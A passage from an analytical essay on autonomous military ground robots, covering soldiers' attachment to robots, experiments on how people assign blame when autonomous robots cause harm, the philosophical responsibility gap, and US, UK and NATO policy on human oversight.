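But the sight of the robot losing its legs and still going could also have given that impression, even without autonomy. The colonel might have been just as upset if a hidden driver had made it crawl forward on its last leg, and a self-driving box with a broken track might not have upset him at all. His reaction also looks more like pity than attachment, since nothing in the story suggests that he would have refused an identical new machine.

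The story also came from Tilden, and the colonel is unnamed. In 1996, Tilden was already telling people who called his machines ugly that a minesweeping robot mustn't look cute, because people would get attached to it and "won't send it out to do its job". The Yuma story fits his point so neatly that it calls for some caution. If it happened as he told it, it also counts against part of his advice, since the machine drew sympathy despite being ugly.

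### Saved lives and identical spares

A robot that takes a blast in a soldier's place spares that soldier whether or not anyone is driving it. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) reports that soldiers gave their scout robots honorary "promotions" and "Purple Hearts", the medal for troops wounded or killed by the enemy. A squad could honor an autonomous wingman in the same way and for the same reasons.

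Autonomy may also lead soldiers to credit a robot for its choices. Suppose a supply robot passes to the left of a fallen tree, and a mine goes off on the right-hand track an hour later. If a soldier was driving, the squad will thank the soldier. If software chose the route, the squad may credit the robot. Van der Woerdt and Haselager cite a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in which people considered a robot more responsible for accuracy in a shared task when it moved autonomously than when it followed instructions. The squad could also credit chance or the firm that wrote the software, and neither would do much to strengthen its bond with the robot.

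Shared history also takes time together, which autonomy can reduce. One owner in the 2007 interviews felt closer to his Roomba than to his Scooba, a mopping robot from the same maker, because the Scooba worked in rooms where he spent little time. Soldiers would similarly spend little time near a wingman that scouts a kilometre ahead, but one that walks beside the squad all day may be more familiar to the infantrymen than a bomb-disposal robot was to anyone outside its crew.

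How much reason a crew has to keep a particular robot depends partly on how its driving software learns. Brady, one of Carpenter's technicians, wanted to keep his robot because he had learned its quirks. If every wingman runs the same trained network, a new one should drive much like the old one apart from small mechanical differences, and Brady's reason would be much weaker. If each robot goes on learning from its own missions and nobody copies what it has learned, the replacement will be worse, and the crew will have a better reason than Brady's to protect the original. Backing up the software would remove that reason, but the crew might still feel attached to the original. A couple in the Roomba study had "some real reservation" about exchanging theirs, named Spot, for another under a repair scheme.

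Bomb-disposal crews hardly had to consider how software updates might affect their attachment to a robot. If an update changes how an autonomous robot moves, a crew attached to its old way of moving might feel that it has lost a familiar robot, even though the vehicle, its name and its painted battle record are the same.

### Two opposed predictions

The prediction that autonomy strengthens attachment assumes that people see more of a mind in a robot that moves by itself, and that they bond more readily with things that seem to have minds. Fairly good evidence links unpredictable behaviour to the appearance of a mind, but it is less certain that this appearance leads to affection. An unpredictable vacuum cleaner is charming partly because its mistakes do little harm, whereas unexpected movements by the XUV at Fort Bliss led to confusion and complaints.

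Social design could also explain bonds that people attribute to autonomy. Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab defines a social robot as an autonomous agent with a body that communicates with people on a social level. According to Engadget's *Who needs friends when robots are this sociable?* (2017), people form far stronger bonds with such robots than with devices that lack social cues. If a squad grows fond of an autonomous wingman that answers spoken orders, its voice may matter more than its ability to drive itself.

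The opposite prediction is that attachment weakens, because much of an operator's bond was with herself and depended on her steering. It also assumes that supervisors pay less attention to each robot and that identical software makes the robots interchangeable. Groom's comparison of autonomous and teleoperated robots goes against the claim about steering, unless her measure mostly recorded liking. The Scooba owner's remark supports the claim about attention, but it is only one man's experience. Kolb's drone and ground operators expected to feel similarly sad about losing a machine, but this doesn't settle the matter because the effects of autonomy and distance could have cancelled each other out.

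Both predictions may be right about different people. Former drivers have the most self-extension to lose. Other squad members, who never had any, could come to see a self-driving robot as more of a character than one a colleague was steering. The case for stronger attachment is somewhat better for them, although the evidence comes mainly from robots in homes. After a few weeks, researchers could test this by offering both groups an identical robot with the same software. Anyone who still preferred the old one would be showing something close to attachment, because quirks and convenience could hardly explain the choice.

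### From attachment to decisions

How much attachment matters to a commander depends on what the unit would do without the robot. Suppose that a leader sends it whenever the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss, and that attachment makes the robot seem more valuable than its price:

send if benefit > chance of losing the robot × (replacement cost + extra value from attachment)

Suppose a robot has a 0.2 chance of being lost on a mission and would cost 100 units to replace. A leader who isn't attached to it sends it on any mission worth more than 20 units. If attachment adds 50 units to the robot's value, the threshold rises to 30, and the leader wrongly holds it back from missions worth between 20 and 30. When the alternative is to send a person up to a bomb, the benefit of using the robot may be thousands of units, and the leader sends it either way. So Carpenter's technicians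 could have been fond of their robots and still been right that this didn't change their decisions.

Wingmen will often do less clear-cut jobs, such as scouting a tree line that the platoon could avoid or watching a road that a drone could watch. A modest attachment to the robot could more easily change the decision to send it on those jobs. Taking the controls away from the operator won't necessarily help, because in both versions of the bomb-disposal run the team leader, who isn't driving, decides whether to send the robot. Autonomy does remove some of the operator's chances to protect the robot, such as approaching a bag more slowly than necessary, but she can still take over at the first sign of trouble.

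The colonel's order at Yuma is a reported case of someone holding a robot back out of sympathy. Since it was a test, stopping put nobody in danger. On a real minefield, a soldier might have had to cross next, and we can't tell from the story whether the colonel would have given the same order.

Attachment would have a more serious effect if it led people to risk their lives to recover a robot. Roomba owners talked of worrying about a robot trapped under a chair and of "rescuing" it. These rescues were safe, so they show only that people will take trouble over a stuck robot, not that they would accept danger for one. If soldiers went out under fire to recover a robotic wingman, it would be hard to tell whether they did it out of fondness, because they might have no spare or want to keep its software out of enemy hands.

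People have excused a robot's errors in ordinary use, at least at home. The owners in the 2007 interviews didn't expect their Roombas to work flawlessly, and 27 of the 30 households changed something about the house to suit the robot. One woman kept buying replacements as the early models failed. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter later followed 30 households for six months. The researchers had given them the Roombas, so these people had not sought out the robot as enthusiasts. According to *New Scientist*, as relayed in a post from UMBC, a university in Maryland, even those who went back to their old way of cleaning blamed their own routine rather than the robot.

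*Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022) lists suboptimal use of a robot among the most benign risks of attachment. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner. In the earlier example of trust as a running prediction, one bad run lowered a soldier's expectation of success from 0.95 to 0.76. If she is fond of the robot and gives the failure half its usual weight, her expectation falls only to about 0.86, and she may leave the robot alone on ground where she should be watching it. Bomb technicians complained freely about dead batteries and lost links, so soldiers may be less forgiving than Roomba owners. But those faults were obvious to the person at the controls, while a poor choice of route that happens to end well is much easier to overlook.

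## Whom people blame when an autonomous robot does harm

Soldiers who excuse a favourite robot for choosing a poor route may be less forgiving once it has injured someone. With teleoperated robots, crews usually faulted the driver because everyone knew the driver had commanded the move. That reason disappears if software chose the move. Psychologists have studied whom people blame in such cases, mostly by asking members of the public to read short stories about accidents. Their results seem to conflict on whether blaming the robot reduces the blame placed on the people involved.

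### Cause, choice and knowledge

Before blaming someone for a harm, people usually judge whether that party caused it, could have acted otherwise, and knew or intended what would happen. Jia, Wu and Sundar write in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* that causality and intention both affect blame for bad outcomes. Dawtry and Callan (2023) argue in *Hazardous machinery* that a robot with agency, roughly the capacity to perceive, plan and choose, seems able to foresee consequences and therefore to have acted less harmfully.

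Suppose again that a supply robot hits a sentry in an unlit lane.

| Question | Driver of a teleoperated robot | Supervisor of an autonomous robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the injury? | Yes, by steering into him | Only indirectly, by sending the robot | Yes, on a path its software chose |
| Could have acted otherwise? | Yes, by braking | Only if she was watching and the link was up | Yes, if people think it makes choices |
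| Knew or intended? | She saw him, or should have | She may have known only that the lane was dark | Yes, if people think it understands what it detects |

When the robot is autonomous, people stop blaming the driver mainly because of the first question, since she no longer steers. The second and third questions are why they start to blame the robot. A teleoperated robot also strikes the sentry, but people treat it as the driver's instrument because it could not have done anything else.

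Van der Woerdt and Haselager filmed robot failures that bear on the second question. Viewers blamed the robot more when it seemed unwilling to do a task than when it seemed unable. But people don't always work through the questions in order. Dawtry and Callan cite research in which people almost automatically blamed whoever directly caused a harm, even if that party had no choice. A robot could therefore get some blame simply because it hit the sentry.

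### From operator to monitor

In *Who Should I Blame?*, one of the earlier experiments on this subject, Kim and Hinds (2006) examined how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect whom people blame and credit. People held the robot more responsible for accuracy when it moved autonomously.

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan tested blame more directly in 2019, in an experiment that North Carolina State University's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* summarises. They gave 164 people stories about human-robot teams that failed at a task. Some stories emphasised the human's part in the failure, others the robot's or the environment's. Participants then allocated blame among all three. According to Wells's *Humans don't love work robots, and that could create a productivity paradox*, the 18 stories were set in military, warehouse and medical workplaces, and Gillan said the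 results were much the same in all three settings.

Participants blamed a non-autonomous robot almost as little as they blamed the environment, and an autonomous one almost as much as they blamed the human. The claim in the university's press release is stronger: participants "usually blamed the robot" if it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. But according to the researchers' abstract, humans still received the most blame overall, so the safer conclusion is that an autonomous robot got a large share of the blame, not necessarily most of it.

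The harm in the stories was also milder than that of a battlefield accident. In one that Wells quotes, a warehouse robot brings the wrong parts to an inspection station and a shipment leaves late. Wells presents the robot as clearly at fault, but it had been "incorrectly stocked" earlier that day, which could easily have been a person's mistake.

Two features of the experiment make it hard to say why blame shifted. When the robot's autonomy changed, the human's job also changed from operating the robot to monitoring it. And if participants had a fixed amount of blame to divide, as the word "allocated" suggests, they could blame the robot more only by blaming something else less.

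### Who gets credit for a robot's ideas

Credit, like blame, depends on judgements about who did what. Gary's (2014) University of Washington dissertation, *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, measured credit without making people divide a fixed amount. Eighty adults watched the same four-minute video, in which a man called Matt designs a Zen rock garden while Robovie, a humanoid robot, shows him pictures and encourages him. Half the participants read that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact by itself, while an experimenter in a hidden room handled the recording. The other half read that the experimenter controlled Robovie's speech, movement and eye contact.

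The Marine and West Point trials did not include this comparison. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much credit each party deserved for its overall contribution, and chose whose names should go on an award for the design.

| Party | Credit if Robovie acted by itself | Credit if Robovie was remotely controlled | On the award if by itself | On the award if remotely controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
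| Robovie | 3.53 | 1.83 | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| Hidden experimenter | 0.85 | 4.13 | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| Robovie's designer or programmer | 4.23 | 3.18 | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Matt | 4.90 | 4.55 | 87.5% | 97.5% |

The four credit scores add up to 13.5 when Robovie acted by itself and 13.7 when the experimenter controlled it, although the questionnaire didn't require the totals to match. When Robovie acted by itself, the experimenter's score was 3.3 points lower, Robovie's was 1.7 higher, and the programmer's was about 1.1 higher. (Matt's small gain was not statistically significant.) So only about half of the credit the experimenter lost went to the robot, and much of the rest went to the programmer, who had made the robot able to act alone.

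People also thought Robovie had more agency when it acted by itself, and in Gary's analysis this accounted for the extra credit it received. She warns that her analysis can't show that agency caused the credit, since participants rated both in the same session. People may also assign blame differently from credit. A squad that praises a robot for finding a covered route might still look for a person to blame when the next route leads into an ambush.

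### A military robot that kills a civilian

Dawtry and Callan studied how much people blame robots and humans for injuries. In Study 1, 145 people each read eight short accident stories drawn from 24 settings. Four of the stories involved an "autonomous robot" and four a "machine", but the two versions of each story were otherwise identical. In one, the robot or machine is moving a metal rod, which impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant. Participants rated the agency and blame of the robot or machine from 1 to 7, and separately rated a manager who was directly responsible for safety.

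People blamed robots 0.29 points more than machines (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.43). They blamed the manager 0.03 points more when the story involved a robot (interval −0.08 to 0.15). People therefore blamed the robot more without blaming the manager much less, if at all.

Study 2 repeated the comparison with 143 people, leaving out the manager, and the gap in blame was 0.35 points. Participants also rated whether the robot or machine could have experiences such as emotions, and gave both scores close to zero. They therefore blamed robots more without thinking that robots felt anything.

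The robots' greater perceived agency seems to explain about half of the extra blame. In Study 1, calling the machine a robot raised its agency score by 0.27, and each extra point of agency was associated with 0.57 more points of blame. Multiplying these gives 0.15 points, about half of the 0.29-point gap in blame. The same calculation for Study 2 gives 0.15 points of a 0.34-point gap. Something else about the label must explain the rest. The link between agency and blame also doesn't always hold. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people gave more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

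A gap of 0.29 on a seven-point scale is small. One of the three questions in the blame score was whether the robot or machine had caused the accident, so some of the gap may reflect judgements about cause rather than fault.

Study 3 moved to a military setting. Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about an armed humanoid robot. They described its sensors, object recognition, navigation and target tracking as more sophisticated to some participants and less sophisticated to others. Everyone was then told about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist, in which a commanding officer ordered a technical operator to deploy the robot. In unclear circumstances, the robot fired its machine gun. The team found two dead men and a wounded girl, who later died. Participants rated how much the robot, the officer and the operator were each to blame for what happened to the girl.

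| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's agency | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Blame for the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame for the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame for the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

People blamed the more sophisticated robot 0.58 points more, a statistically significant difference. Blame for the officer and the operator did not change significantly, and both scored around 5. Even the higher robot score was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on average people still leaned towards saying the robot was not to blame.

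The evidence that the humans kept all their blame is weaker than in Study 1. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true change in the operator's blame could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.55 points, almost as large as the robot's gain, to a rise of about 0.2. Dawtry and Callan also varied how much human oversight the robot had, so the humans' role may not have seemed exactly the same in both versions.

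Individual answers show only slight evidence of a trade-off. People who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer a little less (a correlation of −0.16), but blame for the robot was essentially unrelated to blame for the operator (0.003). If people had been shifting blame directly from the operator to the robot, the second correlation should have been clearly negative.

### Whether blame shifts or is added

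Furlough's participants seem to have shifted blame from the human to the robot, while Dawtry and Callan's blamed the robot more and the humans about the same. One difference between the experiments is that Furlough's human went from operating the robot to monitoring it, whereas the manager and the officer had the same duties in both versions of their stories.

In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick varied how involved the human was but kept the harm the same. Participants blamed soldiers who did the harm themselves more than soldiers who had handed their duties to autonomous robots. When the humans were less involved, or didn't know about the programming that led to the harm, participants shifted blame away from them.

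| Experiment | How the human's role changed | What happened to the human's share |
|---|---|---|
| Furlough and colleagues | From operating the robot to monitoring it | Blame appears to have fallen |
| Gary | From controlling the robot to looking after the recording | Credit fell from 4.13 to 0.85 |
| McManus and colleagues | From acting to handing duties to a robot | Blame fell |
| Dawtry and Callan, Study 1 | No change | Blame changed by 0.03 |
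| Dawtry and Callan, Study 3 | Same duties, though the robot's oversight varied | No significant change |

An explanation based on the human's role fits all five results. The way researchers asked about blame may have exaggerated the shift in Furlough's experiment, but it can't explain Gary's result, because her participants rated each party separately. The severity of the harm is another possible explanation, since people may insist on blaming a human when a child dies but not when a shipment is late. However, severity doesn't explain why blame shifted in McManus and colleagues' studies, where the harm stayed the same. The human's role is therefore the best explanation available, although the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing different experiments. A firmer test would vary the robot's autonomy and the human's role independently in the same story.

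If the explanation is right, a platoon that replaces a teleoperated robot with an autonomous one would probably blame the former driver less for a bad move, because the driver's job has changed. The officer who orders the robot forward still does the same job and would probably get about as much blame as before, even if the new robot is more capable.

Some of the blame may also go to people outside the platoon. Dawtry and Callan cite research on self-driving cars in which autonomy increased blame most for the manufacturer and the government. They didn't ask about the robot's maker themselves, so their results can't show whether its blame changed. (Whether any of these people ought to answer for the harm, and whether an operator becomes a scapegoat, are separate questions.)

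Supervised autonomy falls between these cases. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants judged crashes in cars with two drivers, each a human or a machine. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less if it shared control with a human than if machines had full control, even though the behaviour was identical. When only one driver made a mistake, they blamed that driver as much if it was a machine as if it was a human. They also gave some blame to people in fully autonomous cars who had no part in the driving decisions.

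A squad may therefore blame a robot less for the same action when a soldier is supervising it than when it is alone. The soldier's share of the blame probably depends on whether she had a real chance to step in. A supervisor who watched the robot approach the sentry and did nothing still fails the second question in the blame judgement. If jamming had cut her link ten minutes earlier, she could not have stopped the robot, though people who don't know about the jamming may blame her anyway.

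### Robots that break a rule

Learning that a robot is sophisticated is different from learning that it did something wrong. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm, and either could follow or break a norm. People put more blame on whichever broke a norm, whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

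The stories gave different information, which may explain why this finding seems to directly contradict Dawtry and Callan's. In Dawtry and Callan's raid, nobody knew whether the robot had broken a rule when it fired. If an inquiry showed that it had ignored an order to hold fire, a platoon might well blame the robot's operator less. It is less clear that the platoon would also blame the officer less, because Meier and colleagues studied humans and machines that acted independently, whereas the officer had sent the robot in.

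Research on drone strikes also suggests that people hold machines and humans to much the same standards. In three surveys for *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Magar and Scheutz described a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk a child's life, or cancel the strike. According to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), participants judged the same decision equally wrong whichever of them made it.

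Stuart and Kneer add that in several experiments by Malle and colleagues, roughly 60% to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent. A platoon could divide the same way. Some soldiers might be angry with the robot while others think this makes as much sense as being angry with a rifle. Dilemmas like the missile strike also state what the machine chose, but after a real accident it may be unclear whether the robot chose to fire, mistook the girl for a fighter or had a faulty trigger mechanism.

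In Stuart and Kneer's own experiment, 513 people judged a human, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants blamed all three to a fairly similar degree, and were about as willing to say that the robot knew the risk as that the human or group did. But they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect people sense that blaming a robot after a disaster could let the responsible humans off. If so, a death might turn a platoon's attention back to people. The raid story can't test this, because the girl died in both versions.

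### People who had used the robot themselves

Most participants in these experiments were civilians who read about a robot they had never encountered. They were told what happened, whereas a platoon has to work it out from rumours, a damaged vehicle and perhaps a log file. The participants also had no friend to protect and no fear of being blamed. None of the experiments measured whom soldiers blamed after a robot they had served with hurt somebody.

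People sometimes blame a robot that has wronged them in person. University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an earlier study in which Robovie miscounted participants' scores in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most argued with it, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. A hidden person was controlling the robot, so it only had to appear autonomous for people to blame it. But losing $20 is far less serious than a battlefield injury, and Robovie could converse with participants, which most ground robots can't do.

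In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people used a robot arm to spear food with a fork, with different amounts of help from software. Eight failed to get a bite when the arm was fully autonomous, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. People who failed while sharing control made no such comments. This fits the idea that people blame whichever was in control, themselves or the robot, but it is only a small hint because it comes from a handful of spontaneous comments rather than blame ratings.

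Operators might also blame the machine to protect their self-esteem. Jia and colleagues looked for this bias by sending 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app, then telling them at random that they had ranked first or 68th out of 74. The ranking had no significant overall effect on how much the students attributed the outcome to the app or themselves. The sample was tiny, and the questions were only loosely about blame; one asked whether the app had "deliberately acted in the given way". Carpenter's technicians, however, sometimes took the robot's failures as their own, so a former driver may keep blaming herself after her squad has stopped blaming her.

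Military training may affect these judgements too. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared military and civilian participants who either chose freely whether to give someone a painful shock or acted on orders. The researchers suspected that earlier results from civilians might not apply to soldiers, who may feel less autonomous. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. That study examined how an AI's behaviour affected the cadets' decisions and sense of control, not whom a unit blames after a robot's mistake.

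An army could study that during an exercise by having a robot cause a simulated casualty. Researchers would tell half the soldiers that a person had been driving and the other half that the robot had chosen its own path. They would then ask everyone to rate separately how much they blamed the robot, its operator, the leader who sent it and its maker. If soldiers' answers varied as much as those in Dawtry and Callan's third study, detecting a half-point difference in blame for the operator would take about 170 people in each group. The total of 340 is slightly fewer than the 357 cadets in the West Point study, but the researchers would need more if squads discussed the accident before answering.

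## Who is responsible for a choice that no operator made

Experiments on blame show whom people fault after an accident, but an inquiry has to decide who should be held responsible, based on what each person controlled and could have foreseen. When software picks a robot's route, no person has chosen it, and some philosophers have concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a death along the way.

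### A death in a farmyard

Suppose a captain wants a wingman vehicle on a ridge two kilometres away by half past two. A sergeant supervising four of the vehicles from one console taps the ridge on her map. The software chooses a track through a farmyard because it is slightly quicker than one beside a wood. The captain's map shows the farm, but he has not marked any ground as off limits. As the vehicle passes the barn, a farmer steps out. The vehicle never fires its machine gun, but it doesn't brake in time and kills him.

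| Party | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (the sergeant) | The exact destination, and a stop button while the link was up | That the vehicle might use farm tracks; the danger in the yard only if she was watching |
| Commander (the captain) | Whether to send it, the deadline, areas to avoid, and how many vehicles the sergeant supervised | That people might be at the farm, and any limits the handbook described |
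| Developer | The training examples, how the software weighs speed against passing buildings, and the warnings in the handbook | That armies would use the vehicle near houses, and the errors found in testing |
| Approving authority | Whether the army could use the vehicle, and with what restrictions | That over thousands of runs it would meet civilians |

All four could have prevented the death, but whether any of them should have depends on what they knew. If villagers had told the captain that morning that the family was still at home, he should have kept the vehicle away. If the developer knew that its software often missed people stepping out from behind walls and left this out of the handbook, much of the fault is the developer's, because the captain and the sergeant couldn't allow for it.

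Suppose the sergeant drives a single teleoperated vehicle to the same ridge. She takes the track through the farmyard to save two minutes, sees the barn on her screen, doesn't slow down, and the vehicle kills the farmer. She chose the track and the speed, so she is the first person who must answer for the death. If she had been crawling along and the farmer had stepped out a metre ahead, she might have done nothing wrong. The captain's duties hardly change, since he still set the deadline and could have ruled out the farm. The developer is less responsible, because it supplied the brakes and the radio but didn't choose the track.

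Autonomy removes the operator, the one person who both chose the track and could see it. The other people who shaped the robot's choice made general decisions, some of them months earlier, without this farm in mind.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines undermine this practice, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related argument about war. Together, their reasoning runs as follows:

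1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't do this.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
4. A just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such machines.

The claims about prediction come from Matthias. He concluded that unless people stopped using learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, society would face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge. The claims about punishment and just war are Sparrow's.

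Matthias is right that nobody could predict that this vehicle would take this track. But armies don't require such exact predictions for other weapons. An officer who orders a barrage is still responsible for it, even though the gunner can't say exactly where each shell will land. If predicting a machine "well enough" means knowing what kinds of harm to expect and roughly how often, people can often do that for a learning machine.

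Whether someone can foresee a death depends on how many runs they are responsible for. Suppose that somebody steps out in front of a wingman on one in ten runs through populated areas, and that one time in 200 it fails to stop and kills them. The chance of a death on any single run is then 1 in 2,000 (0.1 × 0.005), so the sergeant has little reason to expect one this afternoon. Over 4,000 such runs, the approving authority should expect about two deaths, with an 86% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰), so it can foresee deaths without knowing where they will happen.

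Such figures are useful only while the software stays the same, and a wingman that keeps learning from its missions may stop behaving as it did in the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* makes this point about adaptive weapons, whose certification may become unreliable in new conditions. Matthias's argument applies more strongly to a wingman that keeps learning.

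Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that merely work out their own path or pursue a target. He thinks it fails for a machine with something like beliefs and goals of its own, because orders influence but don't determine what such a machine does. His example is an aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps to avoid having to guard them. The farmyard wingman only took the route that scored best on measures its engineers had chosen, so by Sparrow's account it is closer to the artillery shell.

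The artillery comparison still has a weak point. Gunners have tables showing how widely their shells scatter, but a captain without similar data for his wingman can't weigh the risk to the farm. It would be unfair to blame him for a danger he couldn't have discovered. But in that case, someone either approved the vehicle without finding out how often it fails, or knew and didn't tell him.

The claim that the machine can't be responsible is easier to accept. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make its target suffer in a way that people would take seriously, and damaging a robot doesn't do that. An army could scrap or retrain the wingman to prevent another death, but that wouldn't punish it.

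Sparrow requires that someone be responsible for deaths in war, but he objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to find that person. A single accident with nobody at fault would not rule a weapon out. The run with the teleoperated vehicle could also end with nobody at fault, so the farmyard death is a reason to object to autonomy only if autonomy makes such cases normal.

### Replies to the argument

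According to Sparrow, armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible. The legal doctrine of "command responsibility" is narrower. It applies when a commander knew, or had enough information to know, that subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take feasible steps to stop them. A robot can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply directly to the farmyard case, and the captain could be at fault only for his own order.

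A better reply is that people are responsible for the decision to use the machine, judged by what they knew or should have found out. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports this, although he uses it to illustrate the gap. A child can act too independently for a commander to control, yet be too immature to be held responsible for a killing. But hardly anyone would consider the commander innocent, because sending a child to fight was already wrong. Sending a robotic wingman to a ridge isn't wrong in itself, so an inquiry has to find a fault in how someone did it, such as ignoring a farm known to be there.

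For cases where nobody is at fault, Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the robots' actions in advance. If a general had accepted this responsibility for the wingman, the farmer's family would at least know who answers for his death, and the general would have had a strong reason to demand better tests. But agreeing to bear the consequences doesn't make someone guilty, and it meets Sparrow's worry about fairness only if the person could have refused, whereas a captain who has to agree before he gets his vehicles has little choice.

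Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that a chain of human responsibility always exists because people decide to develop, approve and deploy such systems. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument, arguing that it rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle. If these critics are right, somebody is responsible for the farmer's death, and any remaining gap is in the evidence. An inquiry may never identify that person if the logs burned with the vehicle.

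This explains many hard cases, but a chain of decisions may contain no serious fault. Complete records might show that the tests were thorough, the farm looked deserted and the sergeant reacted as fast as anyone could. Or they might show four minor lapses, none of which alone would have killed the farmer. Minor lapses are the greater worry, because they become more likely as more people share a choice. Investigators who want a single culprit may then blame whoever was closest to the accident.

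### The nearest human operator

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

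The sergeant could easily end up in this position. Suppose she watches each of her four vehicles in turn for ten seconds, returning to each one every 40 seconds. The wingman takes 15 seconds to get from the farm gate to the barn, and she needs to watch it for five of those seconds to recognise the danger and stop the vehicle. If it reaches the gate at a random point in her cycle, she gets those five seconds only 37.5% of the time (15 ÷ 40), whereas she would always get them if she were watching that vehicle alone.

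But the manual lists her as the supervisor, and the log shows that pictures of the yard reached her console. An inquiry could conclude that she failed to intervene, even though someone in her position usually has no real chance to. Whoever decided that one sergeant could supervise four vehicles had more control over the outcome than she did. She had even less chance to intervene if the console had already shown so many false alerts that hour that another one meant little. But if the link was working and she watched the farmer walk about for 15 seconds without acting, it is fair to blame her.

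### Rules on force and rules on driving

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on military autonomy. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

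The Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the directive's latest revision to January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

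The 2023 directive covers autonomous functions in armed platforms, so it applies to the wingman as a weapon. But its central rules concern the use of force, not which track the vehicle takes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators didn't mean to target. A collision on the way to a ridge doesn't fit that definition well.

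If the wingman had mistaken the farmer for a fighter and shot him, the directive would clearly matter. Some difficulties would remain even if a person had to approve each shot, because, as Sparrow points out, that person may rely on information that software has already interpreted. American targeting doctrine may also be moving away from such approval. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes an unpublished April 2026 revision that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

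The UK's Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI in defence, covers military AI in general, so it can apply to route choice as well as shooting. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, cites version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024, and summarises its standard as "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles add that "clear human responsibility shall apply", but neither phrase specifies how many vehicles one sergeant can oversee.

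The law of armed conflict also separates attacks from other operations. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to verify that the target is military and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Driving to a ridge isn't an attack, but the protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations, including troop movements. The captain owes the farmer that care whether a person or software steers the vehicle. The UK has ratified the protocol and the United States has not, though many of its rules also bind states as customary law. Causing a death through carelessness is rarely a war crime, so any charge would probably come under national military law.

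The Pentagon also has general guidance on AI, which could cover the wingman's driving but isn't binding. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten of more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, if an approving authority doesn't arrange monitoring, it will struggle to learn before a fatal accident about near misses in farmyards.

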